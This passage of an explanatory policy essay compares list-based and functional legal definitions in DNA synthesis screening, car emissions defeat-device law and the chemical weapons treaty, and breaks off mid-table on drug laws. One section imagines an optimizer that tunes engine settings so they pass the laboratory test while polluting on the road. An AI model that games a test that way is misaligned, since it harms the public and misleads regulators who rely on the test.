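*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published the next year, concludes that the patched tools were effective but that new approaches are urgently needed. The patches show that developers can improve the existing method quickly once somebody finds a weakness, but a method that compares sequences still depends on some resemblance to a sequence already in its database.

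The danger is probably smaller than the tax and chip examples might suggest, because finding out whether a designed protein does anything in a cell still takes skilled laboratory work. The regulator can also make design-arounds harder to find by keeping some details of the rule private. One of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is "strategic ambiguity". *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for policies and disclosures that leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

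That goal conflicts with fair notice. But a DNA customer needs much less warning than a chip designer, because a flagged order leads to questions that an honest customer can usually answer, rather than to a fine. Suppliers need to know what the rules require of them, but they can learn that in confidence.

### Screening for predicted function

Abel and colleagues have proposed the most detailed plan so far for a functional definition. Its 21 authors include people from DNA suppliers, screening companies, Microsoft and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets measurement standards. They define a *function of concern* as one that contributes substantially to poisoning a host or causing disease in it. *Function-based screening* would flag a sequence if its predicted molecular properties suggest it could perform such a function, even if it resembles nothing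 on a list.

Patent courts apply a similar test to equivalents. But a court has months to hear experts on a single product that already exists, whereas a supplier has to decide about thousands of orders before making them. A functional test is only practical for suppliers if software can do most of the screening.

The argument that software can do this starts with how rare working proteins are. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, so a short protein of 75 amino acids has 20⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, possible sequences. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ may work even for a simple task like sticking to another molecule, because the chain has to fold into a stable shape and put the right chemical groups in the right places. They argue that these physical constraints also make working proteins predictable, since a model can learn the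 patterns the constraints produce.

The last step is the weakest, because working sequences could be rare and still follow patterns too complicated for today's models, which were trained mostly on natural proteins. According to the proposal itself, nobody knows how far such models will generalise, or when a general-purpose screening model might be ready.

It avoids much of this difficulty by narrowing the question. Predicting everything a protein does is very hard, but a supplier only needs to know whether it can confidently exclude one specific harmful function, and then the next one on a fixed list. In the cookbook example, an inspector only has to rule out a particular poison, rather than work out how every dish will affect every diner.

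A model built for one such question would give one of three answers:

- The sequence almost certainly doesn't have the function, so this model raises no objection.
- The sequence probably has the function, so an expert reviews the order.
- The model isn't confident enough to rule the function out, so an expert reviews the order.

The third answer works like the foundry presumption in the chip rules, since doubt leads to a check. A poorly trained model will therefore tend to create extra work, provided its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. A model that is wrong with high confidence would be more dangerous, which is why the proposal emphasises measuring how reliable a model's confidence is.

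Abel and colleagues expect the best systems to be hybrids that add these models' predictions of function to the current comparison of sequences. Some commercial tools already do a little of this. A hybrid also makes sense legally, because the lists of regulated organisms will remain in force, and a supplier can more easily defend a flag based on a close match with a listed organism than one based on a model's prediction.

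Protein toxins would come first, because scientists have studied them for decades, their effects are fairly well understood, and the law already controls some of them. Proteins involved in viral infection would come next, followed by more complicated functions. Starting with toxins also means the first models would need little secret information, since the important facts about well-known toxins are already in textbooks.

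### Data, false alarms and definitions

A model is trained to recognise a harmful function using examples that have it and examples that don't. For less familiar functions, a good collection of examples would itself be dangerous information. Abel and colleagues therefore want secure institutions to hold the data, train the models and give only the finished models to trusted suppliers, who could then screen for a hazard without seeing the examples. Other users would send their sequences to a screening service.

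Ordinary data is also scarce. Laboratories have mostly measured natural proteins and their close relatives, from a few well-studied organisms, and results from different laboratories are often hard to compare. Better measurements would also help the rest of biology, so this seems the easiest of the problems to fund.

False alarms increase with the number of models. If a supplier receives 10,000 harmless orders a week and one model wrongly flags 0.1% of them, an expert has to review ten orders. If the supplier runs 50 such models, each for a different function, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless orders with at least one flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, which is about 490 reviews a week. With an error rate of 1% per model, there would be nearly 4,000 reviews a week, and the supplier would either go out of business or stop reviewing flags carefully.

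Abel and colleagues recognise that using many separate models may scale badly. They suggest an intermediate step in which several models predict different properties of a protein and the system judges the whole profile. This should reduce false positives, but it makes it harder to explain why the system flagged a particular order.

Someone has to decide which functions count before these models can be built. Biologists have produced at least six databases or vocabularies that describe how pathogens and toxins do harm, but these don't specify which functions justify stopping an order. The new Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is trying to write rules for that. England's building regulator had the same problem with vulnerability. Using a functional definition replaces arguments about the wording of a list with arguments about what to measure, which can take just as long.

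### Possible harm or demonstrated harm

Some of the same experts have argued for a narrower definition. *Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (Godbold, Ternus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a non-viral sequence should be of concern only if its best match has a harmful function demonstrated in published research. Sequences of unknown function from a listed bacterium would no longer count. For viruses, classification by organism would remain a central part of the decision. The paper's main practical concern is cost, because screening is expensive for suppliers and flags on harmless genes waste much of the money.

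A regulator could adopt both this and the later proposal, even though the later one sends an order to an expert when a model is merely uncertain about it. Nine people signed both papers. The 2025 paper mainly addresses over-inclusion, such as flagging a harmless gene because it comes from a dangerous pathogen, while the 2026 paper mainly addresses under-inclusion. The regulator could require published evidence before treating a natural gene as a sequence of concern, and use predictions to look for hazards that no list contains.

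The 2025 standard and the 2026 proposal conflict when a model predicts that a gene nobody has studied might be harmful. Under the 2025 standard, a prediction doesn't count as a demonstration, so the supplier could fill the order. Under the 2026 proposal, an expert should look at it first. The better choice depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Expert review is a sensible, low-effort precaution if the model is usually right, but requiring published evidence looks much more sensible if 99 out of 100 of its warnings are false.

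A strict requirement for published evidence also suits natural genes better than designed proteins. Scientists can study a natural gene for years and agree on its function, but a newly designed protein has no literature. Any rule meant to cover such proteins has to accept some kind of prediction as evidence.

### The US policy of November 2026

These screening methods matter little if suppliers don't have to use them. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the official guidance back to 2010, when it was a voluntary "best practice". The 2024 framework put some pressure on suppliers by requiring researchers with federal funding to buy from those that followed it. But suppliers certified themselves, and Seltzer and colleagues note that the framework gave little guidance on what compliance meant.

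In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit.

Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must check its orders with a NIST-verified *screener* (the system or service that does the comparison), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says that the health department will publish a list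 of certified suppliers, so laboratories won't have to judge suppliers' claims.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. In general, the machine must not start a job until a verified screener has authorised it. Controls on DNA shipments don't apply to buyers who make their own DNA, so this requirement closes a gap similar to the one that remote access opened in the chip rules.

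NIST will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that decides whether an order contains one. Every certified supplier will use the same definition, which addresses the complaint that each firm had to interpret vague guidance on its own. NIST can also update the definition without a new White House policy. The list can presumably move gradually from organisms towards functions as the models improve.

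Any mistake in a shared definition affects everyone who uses it, so NIST will red-team the screeners and suppliers. This is a capability-based test of the control. Suppliers have to show that their systems detect sequences of concern, where previously they only had to state that they had a system. Joshua and colleagues' target is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. Suppliers can end up working towards a published pass rate instead of better detection, so the tests will have to change from year to year and suppliers shouldn't see them in advance.

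The penalties apply to researchers as well as suppliers. After a violation, a laboratory can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

### Buyers without federal money

The policy applies only to buyers with federal funding. This is another structural definition, and a strange one, because a laboratory's funding has no bearing on what a sequence can do. The government uses it because it can attach conditions to its own grants without waiting for Congress. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026), about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

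The practical gap may be smaller. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen them all, and few large suppliers would want to give up universities. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) puts US buyers at 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, so the policy will also influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. But nothing requires a supplier to screen its private orders. The policy "encourages" wider screening but has no way to enforce it, and NTI points out that firms with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

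Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would require all suppliers that sell to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Commerce Department would maintain the list of sequences of concern. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, is also pending.

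NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. It proposes that Commerce issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. It also proposes that NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as natural ones. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the legislation.

The bills have support that is unusual for a new regulation. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole US market, because it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening. Mehta and Hopkins caution that large suppliers may be supporting a rule that protects them from competition, since they can absorb the cost of compliance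 more easily than small ones. They also warn that a law with a fixed list in its text could soon be out of date as AI tools improve. A statute that requires an agency to maintain the definition would avoid this.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It recommends closer checks for riskier orders, but there is no penalty for ignoring it and no funding condition like the American one.

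In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding rule as part of a Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. The rule would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, regardless of who funds the buyer. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and a supplier that broke the rule could owe up to 5% of its annual worldwide revenue.

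## Emissions rules: test procedures, vehicle categories and the ban on defeat devices

Car emissions rules limit carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises and falls with fuel use, and pollutants that harm people directly, such as nitrogen oxides (NOx). The limits may depend on a car's weight, size or category, and officials check compliance with a fixed laboratory test. Manufacturers can optimize against both of these structural features. To protect the test, lawmakers added a functional rule, the ban on defeat devices, but courts still disagree about what it prohibits.

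### Heavier cars with easier targets

Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight. Under the targets for 2010, a petrol car weighing 1,016 to 1,265 kilograms was supposed to travel 16 kilometres on a litre of fuel, but one weighing 1,266 to 1,515 kilograms only 13. Heavier cars need more fuel, so a single target would have put most of the expense on companies that make large cars.

Suppose a company's only model weighs 1,250 kilograms and travels 14.5 kilometres per litre, short of its target of 16. The company could make the car about 10% more efficient, which might take a new engine, or it could add 16 kilograms of equipment. The added weight would increase fuel use by perhaps 0.8%, but it would also lower the target to 13, which the car would easily meet. Over 10,000 kilometres, the original car would burn 690 litres, the heavier one about 695, and a car that met the first target 625.

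In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee looked for this response in official data on new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They found that weights bunched just above the points where the target became easier. When the government moved those points during this period, the bunches moved with them. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the bunching, because buyers' tastes are unlikely to have shifted to the same new weights.

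Ito and Sallee estimated that companies had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of cars in response to the rule. Extra weight wastes fuel and makes a car more dangerous to the people it hits. Using other research on weight and road deaths, they put the safety cost at around $1 billion a year.

Weight-based targets may not always be a mistake. If companies can't trade credits with one another, an easier target for heavy cars can spread the cost of compliance more evenly. A target that changes smoothly with weight would also have an advantage over one that changes in steps, because one extra kilogram would make little difference to a car's target. But it would still reward extra weight, and the added weight would be harder to detect because cars would no longer cluster just above the weight thresholds.

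Vehicle categories create a similar incentive. US fuel-economy rules have long been less strict for "light trucks" than for cars. In 2004 Subaru announced changes to its Outback, including more ground clearance, that would make it count as a light truck, though buyers could still use it as a family car.

### The test and the road

For many years, European officials measured emissions with a test called the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers for 1,180 seconds, covering about 11 kilometres, at a temperature between 20°C and 30°C. Every car followed the same sequence of speeds, so the results were easy to compare, and engineers knew in advance exactly which 20 minutes of driving would be measured.

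Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee examined how companies used that knowledge in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021). They compared official ratings with Dutch fuel-card records, which show how much fuel drivers buy. The gap between the two grew sharply after the EU introduced CO2 targets for carmakers. They estimated that gaming accounted for roughly 70% of the measured improvement over the period.

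Much of this gaming was lawful. A company could, for example, test a car with low-resistance tyres and as little optional equipment as the rules allowed. Reynaert and Sallee also found that buyers probably gained overall, even if the ratings misled them, because gaming was cheaper than real improvements and competition led companies to pass on some of the savings through lower prices. However, the higher emissions harmed the public.

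In 2017 the EU began replacing the old test with a longer and faster one. It also required new cars to carry fuel-consumption meters, so officials no longer have to rely on fuel cards. The European Commission published the first results in 2024, covering cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 on the road than in the new test, and diesel cars 18.1% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, mainly because the official calculation assumed drivers would charge them far more often than they did.

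These gaps reflect more than gaming. Drivers use air conditioning, carry luggage and brake hard, so even a car that wasn't designed to game the test may use more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. Growth in the gap while the test stays the same, as happened under the old European cycle, is better evidence of gaming than the size of the gap in one year.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limit for NOx in official laboratory tests. Their software judged from the way a car was running whether it was being tested, and turned the emission controls down if it wasn't. Any test that followed the published procedure would therefore give a good result, however carefully the laboratory ran it.

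Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by using portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads rather than in a laboratory. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and another 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and the equipment were unlikely to explain the high readings. US regulators then ran their own tests and pressed Volkswagen for an explanation.

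In September 2015 the company admitted using the software. The company had put it in 11 million vehicles and has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

Under the emission limits alone, the software was a design-around. The limits applied to the test, and the cars passed it. The software was illegal because a second rule, the ban on defeat devices, covered how a car achieved its result.

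### The ban on defeat devices

The EU's version of that rule dates from 2007. To count as a defeat device, a part of a car's design has to do three things:

- It senses something, such as temperature, speed or the gear the car is in.
- It does so "for the purpose of" changing how some part of the emission controls works.
- It reduces the controls' effectiveness in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect in normal use.

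The law bans defeat devices with a few exceptions, including one for protecting the engine from damage. The definition combines the two kinds of functional test described earlier, since its second condition concerns purpose and its third concerns effect. A court has to decide how much weight to give each.

The choice matters because manufacturers have ordinary reasons to adjust emission controls. One common control recirculates some exhaust gas into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so reduces NOx. But recirculation also makes the engine less efficient and produces more soot, and in very cold weather it can make the engine run badly or stall. Nearly every manufacturer therefore reduces it in some conditions. The range of temperatures in which recirculation works fully is called a *thermal window*. If a car's thermal window closely matches the temperatures in the official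 test, the manufacturer may have chosen it to protect the engine or to save fuel outside the test conditions.

The EU Court of Justice has read the ban broadly. Its first major ruling, *CLCV* (2020), concerned Volkswagen's test-recognising software. The court held that a manufacturer could not justify a defeat device merely because it kept the engine from clogging up or ageing. The device had to protect against an immediate risk of damage that made driving hazardous.

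Two years later, in *GSMB Invest*, the court considered a thermal window, a device that allowed full exhaust recirculation only between 15°C and 33°C. The device also reduced recirculation above 1,000 metres. The court treated it as a defeat device because driving in colder weather and at higher altitudes is normal in Europe. The court added that a manufacturer can't use the engine-protection exception for a device that operates during most of the year. On this reading, a device can be unlawful because of its effect on ordinary driving, even if it doesn't detect the test.

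### The English case

About 1.6 million people sued carmakers in England, claiming that their diesel cars contained prohibited defeat devices. To decide the main legal questions, the High Court examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The judge counted roughly 40 alleged devices in her ruling of 10 July 2026 (Cockerill, 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*). The claimants said that about seven of these detected the test, but none was the same as Volkswagen's.

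Both sides agreed that manufacturers had no duty to meet the emission limits outside the test. Even so, the claimants argued that the controls should work much the same on the road as in the laboratory, at any temperature from −15°C to 40°C. Cockerill pointed out that even a tiny, momentary reduction in recirculation at −10°C would then be a defeat device. Practically every diesel car of the period would have broken the law. Some manufacturers made arguments almost as extreme in the other direction, which would have left them free to do nearly anything as long as the car passed the test.

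Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense the test, or conditions at its boundary, and must "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better in the test than on the road. It is not enough that the controls are less effective outside the test.

She relied partly on the wording. The definition requires a device to sense something for the purpose of changing the controls, and she reasoned that this means changing them from how they work in the test. Some other language versions of the law use a word closer to "manipulation". The law also had aims besides clean air, such as keeping diesel cars affordable and giving manufacturers time to develop better technology.

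The wording is less clear than that suggests. Cockerill accepted that a quick reading favours the claimants, because the definition ends by referring to reduced effectiveness in normal use. It also lists temperature and speed among the things a device may sense, but never mentions the test. The exceptions are also hard to explain if every defeat device is a kind of cheat, because a manufacturer could then rarely show that the engine needed one for protection. Cockerill acknowledged this and answered that the exceptions may be very narrow.

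Her practical argument is stronger. To apply a test based on effect, the court would first have to decide what counts as normal driving. Experts on climate and driving spent days on this question at the trial, and one had used where people in the EU live, to within a square kilometre, to calculate the temperatures they experience. But nobody had complete data on when and where people drive. Cockerill wrote that "the Court must wonder whether this is the right question".

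The court would then have to determine whether a device made the controls less effective, and none of the proposed methods worked well. One was to switch the device off and repeat the laboratory test, but that can't show the effect of a thermal window that begins outside the laboratory's temperature range. Another compared the amount of NOx that a catalyst removed per kilometre. Suppose an engine produces 250 milligrams per kilometre in the test and the catalyst removes 200. On a steep hill the engine produces 800 and the catalyst still removes 200. By this measure the catalyst is equally effective, although the car's emissions have risen from 50 milligrams per kilometre to 600.

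Measuring the percentage removed would show a fall from 80% to 25%, which describes the problem better. But that percentage also varies as the catalyst warms up, so two drives are comparable only if the conditions are nearly the same. Even repeated laboratory tests of one car could differ by 10%. A test based on effect can therefore take a great deal of work when nobody has fixed the conditions in advance, and the experts' reports in this case ran to over 10,000 pages. These difficulties don't prove that lawmakers meant to require a test-sensing purpose.

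### Devices at the edge of the test

Mercedes had argued for a still narrower definition that covered only devices that recognise the test itself. Cockerill rejected it because manufacturers could easily design around it by setting a device to switch on in slightly wider conditions, so that it was already running when the test began. She therefore included these "boundary devices" and gave two signs of them: their settings are close to the test conditions, and there is no good reason for them to start there.

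A setting near the boundary can have an innocent explanation. Some of the cars had a trap that stores NOx and must be emptied regularly. The claimants objected that manufacturers had arranged for the trap to be empty when the test began. Cockerill thought this acceptable in principle, because otherwise a car's result would depend on how full the trap happened to be.

She also accepted that a manufacturer can sometimes improve a car's performance in the test without cheating. Ford compared this to giving the strongest possible answers in a job application. If the manufacturer already knows that the car would pass with its ordinary settings, the improvement doesn't defeat the test. The improvement is riskier if nobody checked the ordinary settings and the engineers worked on a "test mode" until the car passed.

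Only two of the alleged devices met her definition. One was in some older Peugeot-Citroën cars and changed how fuel entered the engine. The other, in a Mercedes, kept the engine's coolant at a lower temperature for a limited time after a cold start. If the engine started at 20°C to 30°C, the timer ran for 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, a little longer than the 1,180-second test. Mercedes's expert suggested that the lower temperature was a "sweet spot" for reducing pollution, but no document from the time supported that explanation.

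The Mercedes device was unlawful even though the claimants hadn't shown that it made the emission controls less effective, so it would have been lawful under a definition based only on effect. Renault and Nissan won on several other devices, including some that reduced recirculation when the engine was working hard, but would have lost on them under the alternative reading that Cockerill also worked through. According to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a different reading would have caught devices in the cars of every lead manufacturer. Most of the allegations would still have failed, often for lack of proof.

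| | Purpose-based reading | Effect-based reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes coolant device | Unlawful | Not proved |
| Peugeot-Citroën fuel-injection device | Unlawful | Defeat device |
| Some Renault and Nissan recirculation settings | Lawful | Defeat devices |

English law now differs considerably from EU law. *CLCV* still binds English judges because the EU court decided it before the UK finished leaving the EU's legal system. *GSMB Invest* came later, so Cockerill was free to decline to follow it, and she did, partly because the EU court had heard much less technical evidence. She thought the court's rule about devices that operate for most of the year had been "conjured from next to nothing". A thermal window that is unlawful in the EU may therefore be lawful in England.

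The law firm Clifford Chance's analysis, *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, also notes that the claimants established that owners can sue a manufacturer directly for damages if their car contains a prohibited device. How much they can recover is a separate question. Mercedes has since told the court that it owes buyers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

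The definition could still change on appeal. On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). But they can apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and their lawyers intended to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

### If nobody told the software to cheat

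Engineers tune an engine by choosing thousands of numbers that determine how its software behaves. The judgment treats this as work done by people, who hold meetings, write documents and have reasons for their choices. An optimizer could also choose the numbers, and it might produce a defeat device without anyone asking for one, as in Schneier's thought experiment.

Suppose a car emits 150 milligrams of NOx per kilometre with full recirculation and 300 without it, and the limit is 180. Recirculation raises fuel use by 2%. The test takes place between 20°C and 30°C, and only a fifth of real driving happens in that range. An engineer asks a program for the settings that use the least fuel on the road and still pass the test. The program will keep recirculation on between 20°C and 30°C and off at all other temperatures.

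The car's test result is still 150, but its average on the road is 270. The owner saves 1.6% on fuel. The engineer never mentioned a thermal window and may not notice it among the thousands of settings.

It is an open legal question whether this is a defeat device under the English ruling. The word "objectively" suggests that a court could infer the purpose from how the device works. Both of Cockerill's signs are present, because the settings match the test and no engineering reason explains where they begin and end. A manufacturer that couldn't explain its program's choices would be in much the same position as Mercedes with its timer.

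Other parts of the ruling suggest that a human state of mind matters. Cockerill refers to an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose", and the High Court's summary states that there must be an intention to make the controls work differently in the test. Her discussion of test modes also depends on what the engineers knew. The manufacturer in this example could say that it intended only to save fuel and pass the test, which are both lawful aims.

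The engineer gave the program a goal that rewarded low NOx in the test but gave no weight to NOx on the road, so a difference between the two was predictable. A court might treat the decision to use that goal as the relevant purpose, especially if the company saw the road results and sold the car anyway. That would be a sensible extension of the ruling, but it would leave a hard case in which the company honestly tried to include road emissions and the program found a gap in its simulation.

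The EU's next set of rules, Euro 7, may avoid some of this difficulty. It bans "manipulation devices" instead of defeat devices, and these include any element of design that *results in* a car breaking the rules on the road while appearing to comply when tested. This part of the definition mentions neither sensing nor purpose. Read literally, it would cover the program's thermal window whatever anyone intended, provided the car broke a requirement that applied on the road. Cockerill, however, took the new name as support for her view that the older law was about cheating.

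### Testing emissions on the road

The EU began phasing in such requirements after the Volkswagen scandal. In a *real driving emissions* (RDE) test, a car carries portable instruments that measure NOx and the number of fine particles in its exhaust. It drives on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly equal distances in towns, in the country and on motorways. The test applied to all new cars by September 2019.

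A road test comes much closer to measuring the effect the law is meant to limit. Traffic, hills and weather differ from one trip to the next, so a manufacturer can't tune the engine to a known sequence of speeds. In the example above, a road test at 10°C would record about 300 milligrams. The program would have to turn recirculation back on at that temperature, whether or not anyone considered the program's purpose.

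Regulators still have to limit the conditions in which a trip counts. The ordinary range runs from 0°C to 30°C and up to 700 metres above sea level. An extended range reaches −7°C and 1,300 metres, but testers divide emissions recorded in those conditions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. Trips outside both ranges don't count. The rules also have to define unusually aggressive driving in order to exclude it.

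Road measurements are less precise than laboratory ones, so the rules also allow higher emissions in the road test. A diesel car's NOx limit in the laboratory is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The road limit was at first 2.1 times that, or 168 milligrams, and later fell to 1.10 times, or 88 milligrams. The early limit was generous partly to give manufacturers time to adapt, and a company optimizing against it would have had little reason to emit much less than 168 milligrams.

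An optimizer would now look for settings that save fuel in conditions just outside these boundaries. It would gain less than before, because far more ordinary driving falls inside them. If a fifth of driving used to happen in tested conditions and 95% does now, turning recirculation off everywhere else would raise the car's average from 150 milligrams to about 158, instead of 270. Widening the test can therefore prevent much of the pollution that the claimants wanted the defeat-device ban to prevent. Cockerill made a related point when defending her narrow definition, which she thought was less troubling once the test resembled real driving.

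The ban is still necessary, because software could recognise a road test from the equipment that testers attach. The RDE rules cover one such case: if a car's emissions change because somebody is collecting data from its engine computer, that counts as a defeat device.

The EU has no equivalent road limit for CO2. Meters in new cars record fuel use on every trip, in any weather and with any driver, so there is no test boundary for an optimizer to find. The EU currently uses the readings to monitor the gap between laboratory and road figures, but a manufacturer's compliance depends on the laboratory figure. EU law requires the Commission to consider a mechanism that would adjust manufacturers' CO2 figures for this gap from 2030.

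## Rules defined by purpose or effect: chemical weapons and drugs

The English judge decided that the ban on defeat devices was mainly about purpose, while the EU court gave more weight to effect. In the laws on chemical weapons and drugs, legislators have deliberately written rules based on purpose and rules based on effect, usually alongside lists of named substances. Officials have applied these rules long enough to show what functional wording achieves and what problems it causes.

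### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and almost every country has joined it. Members promise not to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a chemical as toxic if its action on the body can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine. The same rule applies to *precursors*, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

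The treaty also sets a condition on what the owner holds. In the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, a permitted purpose exempts a chemical only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Suppose a town's waterworks uses 12 tonnes of chlorine a year and keeps two tonnes in store. That two-month supply would be unremarkable. If the works had 400 tonnes, enough for 33 years, an inspector could doubt the stated purpose from the quantity alone.

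The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the criterion applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical. Chlorine isn't listed, but using it as a weapon still violates the treaty, with no amendment needed. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force used it this way during the civil war.

A rule that defines chemical weapons by their purpose is very hard to design around, because switching to a different chemical doesn't change why someone wants it. Any chemical a search program proposes counts as a chemical weapon if someone makes it to poison people.

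But the definition is broad enough to cover things its drafters never had in mind. Congress copied it into American criminal law, including an exemption for peaceful purposes (reproduced by OpenJurist). Prosecutors used the law against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a former friend's door handle, car and mailbox, giving the friend a minor burn on the thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it didn't believe Congress had meant to cover a local assault. The Court pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought about killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would possess a chemical weapon.

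Exemptions also cause problems. The treaty allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, so the same canister can be lawful or a chemical weapon depending on its use. Countries have argued for years about what else the policing exemption allows. In 2021 the members voted, over objections from Russia and others, that it doesn't cover airborne use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

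### Why the treaty also has lists

Inspectors can't visit every chemical plant in the world to find out why it makes each chemical, so the treaty has three *schedules* that list particular toxic chemicals and precursors. Members report their production and use of these chemicals to the OPCW each year, and inspectors check some of the sites. A plant manager can see from the schedules what to declare, which would not be clear from the general purpose criterion alone.

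Much less depends on the schedules than on the chip thresholds, because a chemical outside the schedules is still illegal as a weapon and escapes only some of the reporting and inspection.

This division of work explains how the treaty has managed with lists that rarely change. Members agreed to amend them for the first time in November 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. Xinhua's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019) quotes the OPCW linking the proposals to an evolving threat and the recent use of chemical weapons. According to the OPCW (2019), the changes would bind every member 180 days after formal notice, without ratification. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers the new reporting duties.

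If the schedules had been the whole prohibition, making weapons from unlisted chemicals would have been legal for those 22 years. In practice the delay weakened detection, because nobody had a specific duty to declare those chemicals. The general purpose criterion covers every chemical meant for use as a weapon, listed or not, but an inspector who has only the criterion doesn't know where to look.

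### What the treaty body has said about AI

Researchers have shown that generative chemistry tools can propose harmful compounds that are not on any list. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits such a compound if somebody intends it as a weapon, so the tools mainly threaten the declarations and inspections, which start from the lists.

In January 2025 the OPCW gave a group of 15 experts a year to study AI. The Director-General called AI a priority but asked the organisation's scientific advisers to keep a broad perspective, according to a record of that year's discussions by the OPCW (2025). The OPCW was also interested in using AI itself. Participants at an earlier conference in Morocco had discussed risks and opportunities and stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits, according to a note on the OPCW's scoping work (OPCW, 2025).

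The experts' report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI could help the organisation anticipate threats that the schedules may not cover. It also warns that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to misuse chemistry. None of its 16 recommendations would change what counts as a chemical weapon. Most concern noticing misuse, training staff and making the OPCW's work more efficient, for instance by having software extract data from members' declarations for a human to check.

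The report gives particular attention to cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. Governments have traditionally monitored who buys certain chemicals and equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer may buy neither, so this monitoring could show only part of the activity. However, a well-run cloud laboratory can keep a digital record of every job, which might be better evidence of a customer's purpose than an invoice.

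The experts also want the OPCW to draw up warning signs for national authorities. They suggest including unusual patterns of queries and the purchase or production of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The second sign is close to the general purpose criterion restated as a checklist item, and it will be just as hard to apply, because a chemist with an unusual but legitimate project may also look suspicious.

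Another recommendation is that the OPCW explore AI tools for finding future threats, including ones that rely on unlisted chemicals. This would be a search by the rule's drafter, like those researchers have proposed for tax law. It would help inspectors prepare, but members would still have to agree to any addition to the schedules. Judging by their record, they would probably close gaps much more slowly than the software found them.

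### Four ways to write a drug law

Drug laws are meant to control substances that people take for their effect on the mind. Legislators have identified those substances in four main ways.

| Method | Example | What a prosecutor must prove about the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | UK Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 | It is on the list |
| Generic class | US HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 | Its structure fits the written description of a family |
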